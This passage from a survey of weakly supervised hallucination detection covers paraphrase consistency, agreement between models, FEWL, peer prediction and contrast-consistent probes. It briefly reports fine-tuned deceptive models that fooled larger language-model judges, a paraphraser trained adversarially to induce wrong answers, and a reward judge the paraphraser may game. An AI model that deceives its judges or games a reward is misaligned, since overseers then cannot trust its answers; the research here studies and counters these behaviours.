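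In the experiments, however, Lin and colleagues set both tolerances to zero. Neither *J* nor the cross-entropy can be negative, so the multipliers can only rise or stay the same. Lin and colleagues introduce the tolerances partly to allow for faulty paraphrases, but they lose that allowance by setting the tolerances to zero.

### How much the paraphrases add

Lin and colleagues tested CCHD on eleven datasets and report F1 scores multiplied by 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of positive verdicts that are right and the share of positive cases that the detector finds. CCHD averaged 79.73. The best competitor, FactCG, scored 77.14 with the same underlying language model as CCHD, DeBERTa, and 78.47 with a different one.

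Three datasets account for 95% of CCHD's lead over the DeBERTa version of FactCG. CCHD scored 7 to 10 points higher on each of them, but an average of only 0.2 points higher on the other eight. On one of the three, a set of expert questions, FactCG was unusually weak, and two older detectors scored higher than CCHD.

*Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, a companion paper by Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), reports two simpler ways of training a DeBERTa detector for the same benchmark. Together with the variants of CCHD, these methods roughly indicate where the gain comes from.

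| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| True labels only (companion paper) | 76.81 |
| Paraphrases added as extra labelled examples (companion paper) | 77.34 |
| CCHD with the label constraint only | 77.38 |
| CCHD with the paraphrase constraint only | 78.43 |
| CCHD with both constraints, fixed multipliers | 77.29 |
| CCHD with both constraints, changing multipliers | 79.73 |

The label constraint alone does almost exactly as well as adding the paraphrases to the training data, as expected, since both teach the detector that a paraphrase has the same label as its original. The paraphrase constraint adds more. The low score with fixed multipliers is harder to explain, because multipliers that are allowed to change do so slowly. If a detector exceeds a tolerance by 0.1 on average, 1,000 steps raise the multiplier by only 0.1. There are no figures for the variation between training runs, so some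 of these differences may be chance.

Every row in the table uses true labels. Even the variant with only the paraphrase constraint keeps the classification loss, and Lin and colleagues also use labelled data to choose the cut-off for a verdict. The result is therefore evidence that paraphrase agreement adds to human labels, but not that it can replace them.

Paraphrases may reduce the number of labels needed. The companion paper's detector, CPIL, first learns to represent an example and its paraphrases similarly, and to represent supported and unsupported claims about the same document differently. A small classifier then learns to predict the verdict. With roughly 170 labelled examples (about 1% of a set of 16,700), CPIL averaged 79.14. It still needs some labels to find the pairs of claims it should represent differently.

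### A judge that never changes its verdict

Without true labels, the paraphrase constraint has trivial solutions. A judge that gives every claim a probability of 0.99 has *p* = *q* for every pair, so *J* is always zero and the constraint is satisfied. A judge that scores claims only by topic also satisfies it, as long as the translation preserves the topic. Reversing every verdict, by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* and *q* with 1 − *q*, also leaves *J* unchanged. Paraphrase agreement can discourage a judge from relying on wording, but it does not favour an accurate judge over one that is always wrong.

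True labels rule out this solution. If 70% of claims are supported, the judge that always answers 0.99 has an average classification loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61, or 1.39. Always answering 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.61, and the judge can reduce it further only by distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, observed this collapse. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that answers questions about images, to give the same yes-or-no answer to rephrased questions about chest X-rays. They used the Jeffreys divergence as the loss and no true labels. The model began to answer "Yes" to every question within the first pass through the training data. Its accuracy fell to chance because the correct answer to half of the test questions was "No".

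Adding a classification loss prevented the collapse. Paraphrasing then changed the answer to 7 of the 158 test questions (4.4%), down from 23 (14.6%). Correct answers went from 133 to 130, so the model became much more consistent but not more accurate. On X-rays from another source, accuracy rose slightly, from 66.4% to 69.4%.

Training a model to agree with itself across prompts, without a supervised loss, does not always cause collapse. *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2022) trained models this way. When *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) applied the same consistency loss to a Qwen model, average F1 rose by 1.4 points. The 2025 paper's own method trains on the majority answer across reworded prompts. On the three datasets where that majority was least reliable, the method increased agreement, but F1 barely changed or fell.

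A constant judge, which gives every claim the same score, would have an AUROC of 0.5 because all scores are tied, but it could still have a high F1. If 70% of claims are supported and F1 treats "supported" as the positive verdict, a judge that calls every claim supported has an F1 of 82, which is higher than CCHD's average. The share of supported claims differs between datasets, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without a constant judge's score for comparison.

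### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A paraphrase can also change a claim's meaning. Back-translation might turn "The firm will probably cut 300 jobs" into "The firm will cut 300 jobs", which a document about tentative plans does not support. The label constraint then trains the detector to accept an unsupported claim, and the paraphrase constraint trains it to treat the two claims alike, ignoring a small difference that a truthfulness judge has to notice. If the translation program regularly drops words like "probably", the label errors are systematic.

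Expert vocabulary makes such changes easy to miss. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat "Is there evidence of mass?" and "Can you see a tumor?" as equivalent, but a mass in the lung can be an abscess, so a model that answers the two questions differently may be right both times.

Neither paper by Lin and colleagues measures how often back-translation changes the meaning, but their results suggest that the choice of language matters. CCHD did best with French (79.73), followed by Chinese (78.86) and Spanish (78.36). Lin and colleagues suggest that French preserves meaning better because it is close to English. With CPIL, however, Chinese did best (77.37), ahead of French (75.55) and Spanish (71.97), and they suggest that a more distant language is better because it produces more varied wording. Both explanations were proposed after the fact, and neither explains why Spanish, which is about as close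 to English as French, came last both times. With Spanish alone, CPIL scored almost five points below a detector trained on labels without paraphrases.

An entailment test could filter out faulty paraphrases, as Lin and colleagues propose for future work. The filter would have the usual weaknesses of entailment tests, and a very strict one would leave mostly near-copies, which are unlikely to be faulty but add little to the detector's training.

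### Searching for wordings that expose errors

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep the meaning of a question but lead another model to answer it wrongly. Both models started as Qwen2.5-3B. The training set contained about 7,000 factual questions that the answering model got right in their original wording.

GRPO trains both the paraphraser and the HCPD judge. In the first stage, a paraphrase gets 1 point if DeepSeek-V3 judges that it preserves the meaning, plus up to 1 point for differing from the other paraphrases in its group. If the meaning has changed, it gets nothing. In the second stage, the answering model responds to the paraphrase, and DeepSeek-V3 compares the response with the known answer. A partial mismatch adds 1 point, a clear error adds 2, and a correct response reduces the whole reward to zero.

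Yu and colleagues again tested only on questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows how often paraphrases judged equivalent led to a wrong answer on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions.

| Answering model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% |
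| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

Because these figures concern right answers, a rule that labels an answer "true" only if the model keeps it across five such paraphrases would label 87% of Qwen2.5-3B's right answers "false", and 26% of GPT-5's. Rewording can expose errors that resampling misses, but a strict test also mislabels many right answers. Ordinary rewordings should lead to fewer wrong labels, since this paraphraser was trained to cause errors.

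Faulty paraphrases may cause some of the apparent errors. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 judged 87.5% of the paraphrases equivalent to the original. Two other language models accepted 85.8% and 83.7%, and human annotators accepted 83% of a sample. DeepSeek-V3, which also supplied the reward, was the most lenient of the four. This is plausible because a paraphraser can earn reward by changing the meaning in ways that its judge overlooks. If the rates hold for the same paraphrases, at least 4 in 100 passed DeepSeek-V3 but would have been rejected by people. Faulty paraphrases could therefore account for a large part of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate on single TruthfulQA paraphrases, but they hardly matter for Qwen2.5-3B, which failed after 48%.

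Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases, pairing each with the correct answer from the dataset. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model therefore seems to have become more consistent on facts it already knew rather than learning new ones. But the comparison did not include a model fine-tuned on the original wordings, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the paraphrases.

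This method uses correct answers from the dataset at every stage, to select the training questions, determine the reward and provide targets for fine-tuning. It also produces a paraphraser and a steadier answering model, not a truthfulness judge, although its paraphrases could help train or test one.

### Errors that survive rewording

Rewording can expose some errors but not others, depending on their cause. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a semantic illusion if an equivalent wording corrects it and a confabulation if it recurs in any wording. A semantic illusion suggests that the model has the relevant knowledge but the original wording failed to retrieve it.

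Ganesh and Shokri make a similar distinction between guesses, which they expect to change with the prompt, and learned myths, which they expect to persist. In their example, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version make the same error on a medical question, but only the instruction-tuned model repeats it consistently. A label based on paraphrase agreement would mark that wrong answer as true.

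The experiments in *SAC3* give some idea of how many errors the method misses. In a test on the senator questions where every answer was false, the method flagged an answer if at least half of the rewordings contradicted it. It flagged 97.0% of the false answers with GPT-3.5, but only 61.6% with GPT-4 and 66.3% with Google's PaLM 2. (The paper describes the set used to compare models as balanced between true and false answers, but its GPT-3.5 figures match those for the all-false set.) Resampling flagged only 18.4% with GPT-4, so rewording was still a clear improvement.

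### Linking an answer to the model's own verdict

A model's verdict on its own answer provides a different kind of constraint. When the model is prompted to judge whether its answer is factually correct, the answer and the verdict have the same label if the verdict is "Yes" and opposite labels if it is "No". For example, suppose the model wrongly answers "Norway" to the question about the 1948 Winter Olympics. A verdict of "Yes" would also be wrong, while "No" would be right.

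Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, build this rule into the training of two detectors. One predicts whether the model's answer is true, using internal signals such as activations recorded while the model answers. The other predicts whether the model's verdict is right, using signals recorded while the model gives that verdict. Each detector has an ordinary classification loss, and a further loss penalises the gap between their predictions after the rule has translated one into the other. Only the answer detector is needed after training, so the model does not have to give verdicts in use.

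The consistency loss puts more weight on the less accurate detector, which therefore has to change its prediction more. Suppose the false answer "Norway" receives the verdict "No". The answer detector gives a probability of only 0.3 that the answer is false, while the verdict detector gives 0.8 that the verdict is right, which implies a probability of 0.8 that the answer is false. The gap is 0.5. The weight is ln(1 + 0.8/0.3), or 1.30, for the answer detector and ln(1 + 0.3/0.8), or 0.32, for the verdict detector. Calculating these weights requires the true label, so even the consistency loss depends on labels.

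The labels come from known answers. A program looks for matching text, an entailment model handles most of the remaining cases, and GPT-4o-mini labels the unclear ones. People who checked 800 examples agreed with 96.1% of the labels.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the average score of the SAPLMA probe from 73.9 to 75.2 on four datasets. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 for true answers and the F1 for hallucinations. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score below 50. The gain was larger, 2.6 to 4.3 points, when Mi and colleagues trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth. They suggest that cues specific to one dataset rarely appear in both the answer and the verdict, so the constraint makes the detector less likely to rely on them.

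Without labels, this constraint would also have a trivial solution. If the answer detector classifies every answer as true, and the verdict detector classifies every "Yes" as right and every "No" as wrong, the two never conflict.

Mi and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two views cannot in principle correct a case that both get wrong. Some of these cases still improved in their experiments, and they attribute this to the training on true labels. The limit matters most for self-consistent errors, because the same model produces the answer and the verdict. Mi and colleagues do not report results for these errors separately, so it is unknown whether a detector trained this way catches more of the myths that a model repeats and then confirms.

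## Training on agreement between different models

A model that has given a false answer often confirms it when asked, but a different model may not make the same mistake. Some researchers therefore keep only the training examples on which several models agree, and others score an answer by its similarity to other models' answers.

### The OPDAI detector

*OPDAI at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early detector of the first kind, built for a competition on detecting hallucinations in machine-written translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions. The organisers supplied 60,000 unlabelled examples, 80 labelled trial examples and 1,000 labelled validation examples, and kept 3,000 for the test. Participants knew which model had written the text in only one of the two tracks.

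The team first compared nine open-weight models on the validation data and chose a Mixtral model with 14 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 0.747 in the track with unknown models. A prompt with a better task description, eight labelled examples and step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.792. For translations and paraphrases, the prompt also contains the standard answer, so the detector can compare the text with a reference instead of having to determine the truth without one.

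The team then ran the prompted model on the unlabelled examples under several sampling settings and kept those on which its verdict stayed the same. They also ran other strong models on the examples and dropped any on which the models disagreed. Finally, they sampled from the rest to get equal numbers of both verdicts, which left 35,600 examples, or 59%. Wei, Chen and colleagues do not report how many examples the agreement filter removed and how many the balancing did.

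They fine-tuned five models on these labels. The accuracy of the smallest, Mistral-7B, rose from 0.655 to 0.806 on the validation data, while that of Mixtral, which had supplied the labels, fell from 0.792 to 0.780. With about 500 validation examples per track, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.018, so both results are within one standard error of 0.792. Mistral-7B seems to have caught up with Mixtral, which did not improve from training on its own filtered judgments.

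The final system combined several fine-tuned models by weighted vote. It scored 0.836 and 0.805 on the two tracks of the test, compared with 0.741 and 0.756 for GPT-4, and came second and fourth. Wei, Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the training labels directly affects performance. However, they did not train a detector on unfiltered labels or on one model's labels, so it is unknown how much agreement between models contributed. The system also used human labels to choose the model, the prompt, the training checkpoints and the voting weights.

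Several later detectors, including those in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, rely on one strong judge instead. The detector in *HalluCounter* (2025) was trained on answers from six models, but all its training labels came from Qwen2.5-32B. Three candidate judges agreed with human annotators about equally often on 500 examples, and Qwen was cheap to run. Whether a second and third judge would have improved the labels depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the first.

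### Three judges

Suppose three judges give true-or-false verdicts on claims, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. A unanimous verdict is therefore right 0.512/0.520, or 98.5%, of the time. If the judges all make the same errors, they always agree, and their verdict is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge's.

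Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the cases in between. It assumes that problems vary in difficulty and that models err independently on problems of equal difficulty. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between two models' errors, and *s* the probability that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. The probability that all *M* models give that wrong answer is

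The formula is *s*ᴹ × Π ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), where *k* = 1/ρ − 1 and *j* runs from 0 to *M* − 1.

For true-or-false verdicts, *s* is 1 because there is only one way to be wrong. With three judges, an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.47, *k* is 1.13 and the probability of a unanimous error is 0.2 × (1.23/2.13) × (2.23/3.13), or about 0.08, which is ten times as high as for independent judges.

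The table applies the formula to the average correlations Liu measured. These come from models that solved problems, so they are only a rough guide to those for models that judge claims.

| Correlation between errors | Claims with a unanimous verdict | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 52% | 98.5% |
| 0.47 (models from different families) | 75% | 89% |
| 0.52 (models from one family) | 77% | 88% |
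| 0.68 (samples from one model) | 85% | 85% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 80% |

As the models' errors become more correlated, the filter keeps more examples, but a larger share of their labels is wrong, so a high retention rate doesn't mean the labels are good. At realistic correlations, about one label in nine is still wrong after filtering. These errors are also more likely to be systematic, because three models that are all wrong about an example are often wrong for the same reason.

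### The jury study

Liu's panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once without seeing the others' work.

| Benchmark | Panel's accuracy on all problems | Problems with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
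| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Agreement is a very good label in mathematics, where wrong calculations can end in many different results. It is a much weaker label on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have at most ten options. The panel was unanimous on 480 of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and wrong on 143 of those. True-or-false verdicts are more like MMLU-Pro than mathematics, because judges that are wrong about the same statement must give the same verdict.

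The GPQA figures need some caution because an accuracy of 36.9% is low for models of this strength and the panel was unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions. Liu inspected the six unanimous errors and found that two were correct answers that the grading program had failed to recognise. Counting them as correct would raise accuracy on the unanimous questions from 20 to 22 out of 26. Each of the other four errors had a cause common to all the models. In one, all four models counted the accelerating phases of a particle accelerator in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

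After Liu replaced *s* with the measured shares of several popular wrong answers, the formula predicted the panel's accuracy on seven benchmarks with an average error of 0.028. The formula has no parameters fitted to the result, but *a*, ρ and *s* have to come from problems with known answers (Liu estimates that a few hundred suffice). Someone building a labelling filter for questions without known answers therefore can't use the formula to find out how good the labels are.

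It is less clear that models from different families make a better panel than related ones. Their correlation averages 0.47, against 0.52 for related models, but it is higher on three of the five benchmarks. Most of the difference in averages comes from AIME-2024, which has only 30 problems.

On the same 30 problems, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples of one model, matched for average accuracy. The mixed panels chose the right answer 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more often, but their agreement was worse at separating right choices from wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. A labelling filter relies on agreement to make that separation, so a mixed panel's advantage in answering questions does not necessarily carry over to labelling.

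Liu also used the panel's agreement to train a model that answers questions, not a judge. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems, then trained on those that matched the majority answer of three other models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when it trained on solutions that matched the true answer and 1.5 points when it trained on those that matched its own majority answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.5, 10.5 and 9.0 points respectively, so the panel no longer had an advantage over the model's own majority. Each figure comes from a single training run.

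### Shared errors in current models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. For the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

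Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with that information. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. This may be partly because the questions that accurate models still get wrong are likely to have an especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the benchmark counts as wrong.

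Shared training data or a shared teacher (a model whose outputs other models learn from) should strengthen the effect, but developers rarely disclose enough to test this. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. The OPDAI team chose its judges from the Mistral and SOLAR families, and SOLAR's developers started from the weights of Mistral-7B, so the models in the team's filter were probably far from independent.

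Newer measurements also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But surprising events make all forecasters err in the same direction, and the human figures come from different questions.

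The overlap of only 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found is consistent with these results, because they counted all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model answered correctly. Two models can share few errors overall and still agree on most of the questions they both get wrong.

Shared errors also distort labels when a single model is the judge. Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked an error as correct whenever it made the same one. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong.

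### The ceiling on self-consistency

Despite these shared errors, a second model can improve detection. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first examined how much information one model's samples contain. They drew ten answers to each question and recorded in a matrix how strongly each answer entails every other. Semantic entropy and related measures are formulas applied to such a matrix. Xue and colleagues then trained a graph neural network on answers labelled by GPT-4 to find the best formula they could.

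On SQuAD and TriviaQA, the best existing method performed close to this supervised network for all three models tested. This suggests that a better formula would improve performance only slightly. However, the best achievable performance depends on the entailment model that fills in the matrix. Hoche and colleagues improved semantic entropy considerably with a better test of equivalence, which changes the matrix.

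Xue and colleagues then added ten answers from a second model and recorded how strongly the first model's answers entail them. The ceiling rose, even when the second model was the weaker one. A simple weighted average came close to the new ceiling:

(1 − λ) × *D*_self + λ × *D*_cross,

where each *D* is 1 minus the average entailment. If the first model always answers "Norway" to the Olympics question and the second always answers "Switzerland", *D*_self is 0 and *D*_cross is 1. With a λ of 0.5 the score is 0.5, while self-consistency alone would give 0 and accept the false answer. If both models always answer "Norway", the score is 0 again.

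With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Some of this gain probably comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When a much weaker model checked Llama-3-70B's answers, performance peaked at an intermediate number of checks and then declined.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues call the second model only when the first model's answers are neither very consistent nor very inconsistent. They kept 95% of the gain while checking 72% to 87% of the questions. But this rule accepts the most consistent answers unchecked, including self-consistent errors. It also needs labelled validation questions to set its thresholds.

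### Which examples unanimity removes

Keeping only unanimous verdicts also changes which cases a judge learns from. In an example with 1,000 claims, 600 are easy and 400 are hard. Three judges are each right 95% of the time on easy claims and 57.5% on hard ones, which again averages 80%. Their errors are independent at each level of difficulty.

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All |
|---|---|---|---|
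| Before the filter | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Unanimous and right | 514 | 76 | 590 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 0% | 29% | 5% |

The labels are 95% correct, but nearly all the wrong ones are on hard claims, which now make up 17% of the examples instead of 40%. The judge therefore has few hard claims to learn from, and the wrong labels among them train it to repeat mistakes that the three models share.

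In Salehmohamed and colleagues' data, the label from string matching and similarity tended to conflict with the language model's verdict when a response was partly supported, paraphrased the known answer, or came close to it without full support from the passage. A truthfulness judge is most useful for such cases. Averaging the two labels, as they suggest, would keep these examples and give them an intermediate label such as 0.5.

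The filter can also change the mix of subjects. Before filtering, Liu's benchmarks contain 15 GPQA questions for every 100 GSM8K problems. Keeping only unanimous answers reduces that to 2 for every 100. A judge trained on the filtered data would learn mostly from arithmetic.

Training only on clear cases may also make a judge too confident about borderline ones. OPDAI offers slight evidence of this. The competition used a rank correlation to measure how well a detector's probabilities matched the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. After the Mixtral model was trained on its own unanimous verdicts, its correlation fell from 0.707 to 0.675 in one track and from 0.690 to 0.657 in the other. Without a comparison to unfiltered labels, we can't tell whether the filter caused the drop.

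### FEWL

*Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced FEWL, which scores an answer *y* to a question *x* by comparing it with the answers *hᵢ*(*x*) of *N* reference models. FEWL gives more weight to models that seem more reliable on the subject, instead of discarding disagreements.

To estimate expertise, a language model writes up to 25 deliberately wrong answers to the question, each with a corrected version such as "Watermelon seeds are not poisonous". Reference model *i* receives the value

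*rᵢ* = (highest similarity of *hᵢ*(*x*) to a corrected answer) − (highest similarity of *hᵢ*(*x*) to a wrong answer),

and its weight is λ*ᵢ* = exp(*rᵢ*) / Σ exp(*rⱼ*). FEWL then subtracts a "laziness penalty" for answers that would fit similar questions *x*′ just as well. In the version that Wei, Yao and colleagues mainly use, the score is

(1/2*N*) Σ [tanh(λ*ᵢ* × sim(*y*, *hᵢ*(*x*))) − tanh(average of sim(*y*, *hᵢ*(*x*′)))].

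The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and compresses large ones.

For example, two reference models might be asked which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. One, with a weight of 0.69, answers "Switzerland", and the other, with a weight of 0.31, answers "Norway". Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they name the same country and 0.2 if they don't. The similar questions are about the 1936 and 1952 games, and both models correctly answer "Germany" for 1936 and "Norway" for 1952. "Switzerland" then scores 0.07 and "Norway" scores −0.16, partly because "Norway" is also the answer to the 1952 question.

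The penalty can also lower the score of the correct answer. Switzerland hosted the 1928 games too, so replacing the question about 1952 with one about 1928 lowers the score for "Switzerland" to −0.10 and raises the score for "Norway" to 0.01. FEWL then ranks the false answer higher. Wei, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples are easy to find, but when they checked TruthfulQA, the correct answers to similar questions were usually wrong for the original one.

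The method comes with a theorem. On average, the model that would score highest against perfect reference answers also scores at least as high as any other when other models supply the references. The proof makes three assumptions:

- Each reference model's expertise is the same for all questions.
- All models choose from the same set of possible answers.
- Once the best answer is known, the tested model's answer reveals nothing more about a reference model's answer.

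The third assumption rules out shared misconceptions. If the tested model and the reference models have learned the same myth, their answers match each other better than they match the truth, and the method can rate the myth above the truth. The estimate of expertise has a similar weakness, because a model that has learned a myth may list the truth among the wrong answers it is asked to produce.

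On 940 questions from the CHALE dataset, FEWL with GPT-4 ranked the correct answer above a hallucinated one 73.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% when the weights were equal and 65.9% for similarity to a single GPT-4 answer. To save time, all the reference answers in this test came from one model, so the results show that the weights and the penalty help, but not that using different models helps.

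Wei, Yao and colleagues also used FEWL to select training data. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model, on the answer with the highest FEWL score for each TruthfulQA question in the training set. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the original model.

| Training answers chosen by | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Similarity to one GPT-4 answer | 66.7% |
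| FEWL with GPT-4 | 71.6% |
| True labels | 76.4% |

With roughly 150 test questions, differences of 5 points could be due to chance. GPT-4 also supplied the reference answers and judged helpfulness and harmlessness along with truth. The experiment did not train a judge, although the same scores could serve as weak labels for training one.

### Learning whom to trust

Labelled questions allow a more direct estimate of how to combine models. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a network on features such as the similarity between three models' answers. The network was 8.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote and 4.6 points more accurate than the best single model. This shows how informative patterns of agreement are, but the method still requires labels, since the network learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers.

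*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined the forecasts of 15 models, using weights learned from past questions. The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (rank correlation 0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation could be due to chance. If it holds, FEWL's focus on expertise leaves out the independence of errors, which is important because an expert model that makes the same errors as the others adds little.

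Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, take a different approach that needs no labels. Their method, peer prediction, rewards an answer for helping to predict other models' answers, even if it differs from them. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after it reads model A's answer. Model A's score is

ln P(B's answer | A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

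If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, model A's reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so an informed answer is useful even when the others are mistaken.

The expert can be much smaller than the model being trained. Qiu and colleagues used rewards from an expert with 0.135 billion parameters to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made deceptive, and this restored most of its lost truthfulness. Ordinary language-model judges did worse than chance when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

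Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, where no model can expect to gain by deviating while the others are honest. The basic proof assumes that all models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are distributed, and a second proof instead assumes a large and varied pool of models. Honesty here means reporting what a model believes, so an honest answer can still be false. If many models believe the same myth, a model that repeats it earns a reward because its answer helps predict the others' answers.

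## Finding truth from contradictory pairs of statements

Peer prediction uses only the models' answers, but their activations may contain better information. For example, a model trained to imitate human text may output a common misconception even though its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) to find this distinction without labels. CCS trains a probe on pairs of contradictory statements. Its training signal is the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

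### Turning a question into two statements

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one for each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative". One text in each pair is true, but CCS does not need a label for which one. The model reads both texts, and CCS records the activations at the last token of each.

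The texts in a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, which is much easier to detect. A probe that gave every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0 would satisfy the rule perfectly without detecting truth. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activations of all "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

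Suppose a single number represents the activations. The ending "Yes" adds 10 and "No" subtracts 10, while a true text adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1.

| Text | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes (true) | 11 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No (false) | −11 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes (false) | 9 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No (true) | −9 | 1 |

The averages are 10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", so subtracting them leaves only the effect of truth. This works only if the right answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. If it were "Yes" for both questions, the averages would be 11 and −11, and the subtraction would leave 0 for every statement. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both answers were equally common, which requires knowing the answers.

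### The two loss terms

The probe is a logistic regression that turns the normalised activations into a probability that the text is true. With *p*₊ for the "Yes" text and *p*₋ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so it would also be zero if every text had a probability of 0.5. The confidence term, on the right, prevents this solution because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

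| Pair | *p*₊ | *p*₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A judge that gives every text a probability of 0.99, which satisfies a paraphrase constraint, would have a loss of 1.94 here.

After training, the probe's estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of *p*₊ and 1 − *p*₋. The loss can have several local minima, so Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

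### Gains over zero-shot answers

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, entailment, story endings, common sense and questions about a passage. They compared it with zero-shot answering, in which the model gets no worked examples and the more probable option counts as its answer. They also adjusted the cut-off for these answers so that each option was chosen half the time. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

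| Model | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | CCS | Probe trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
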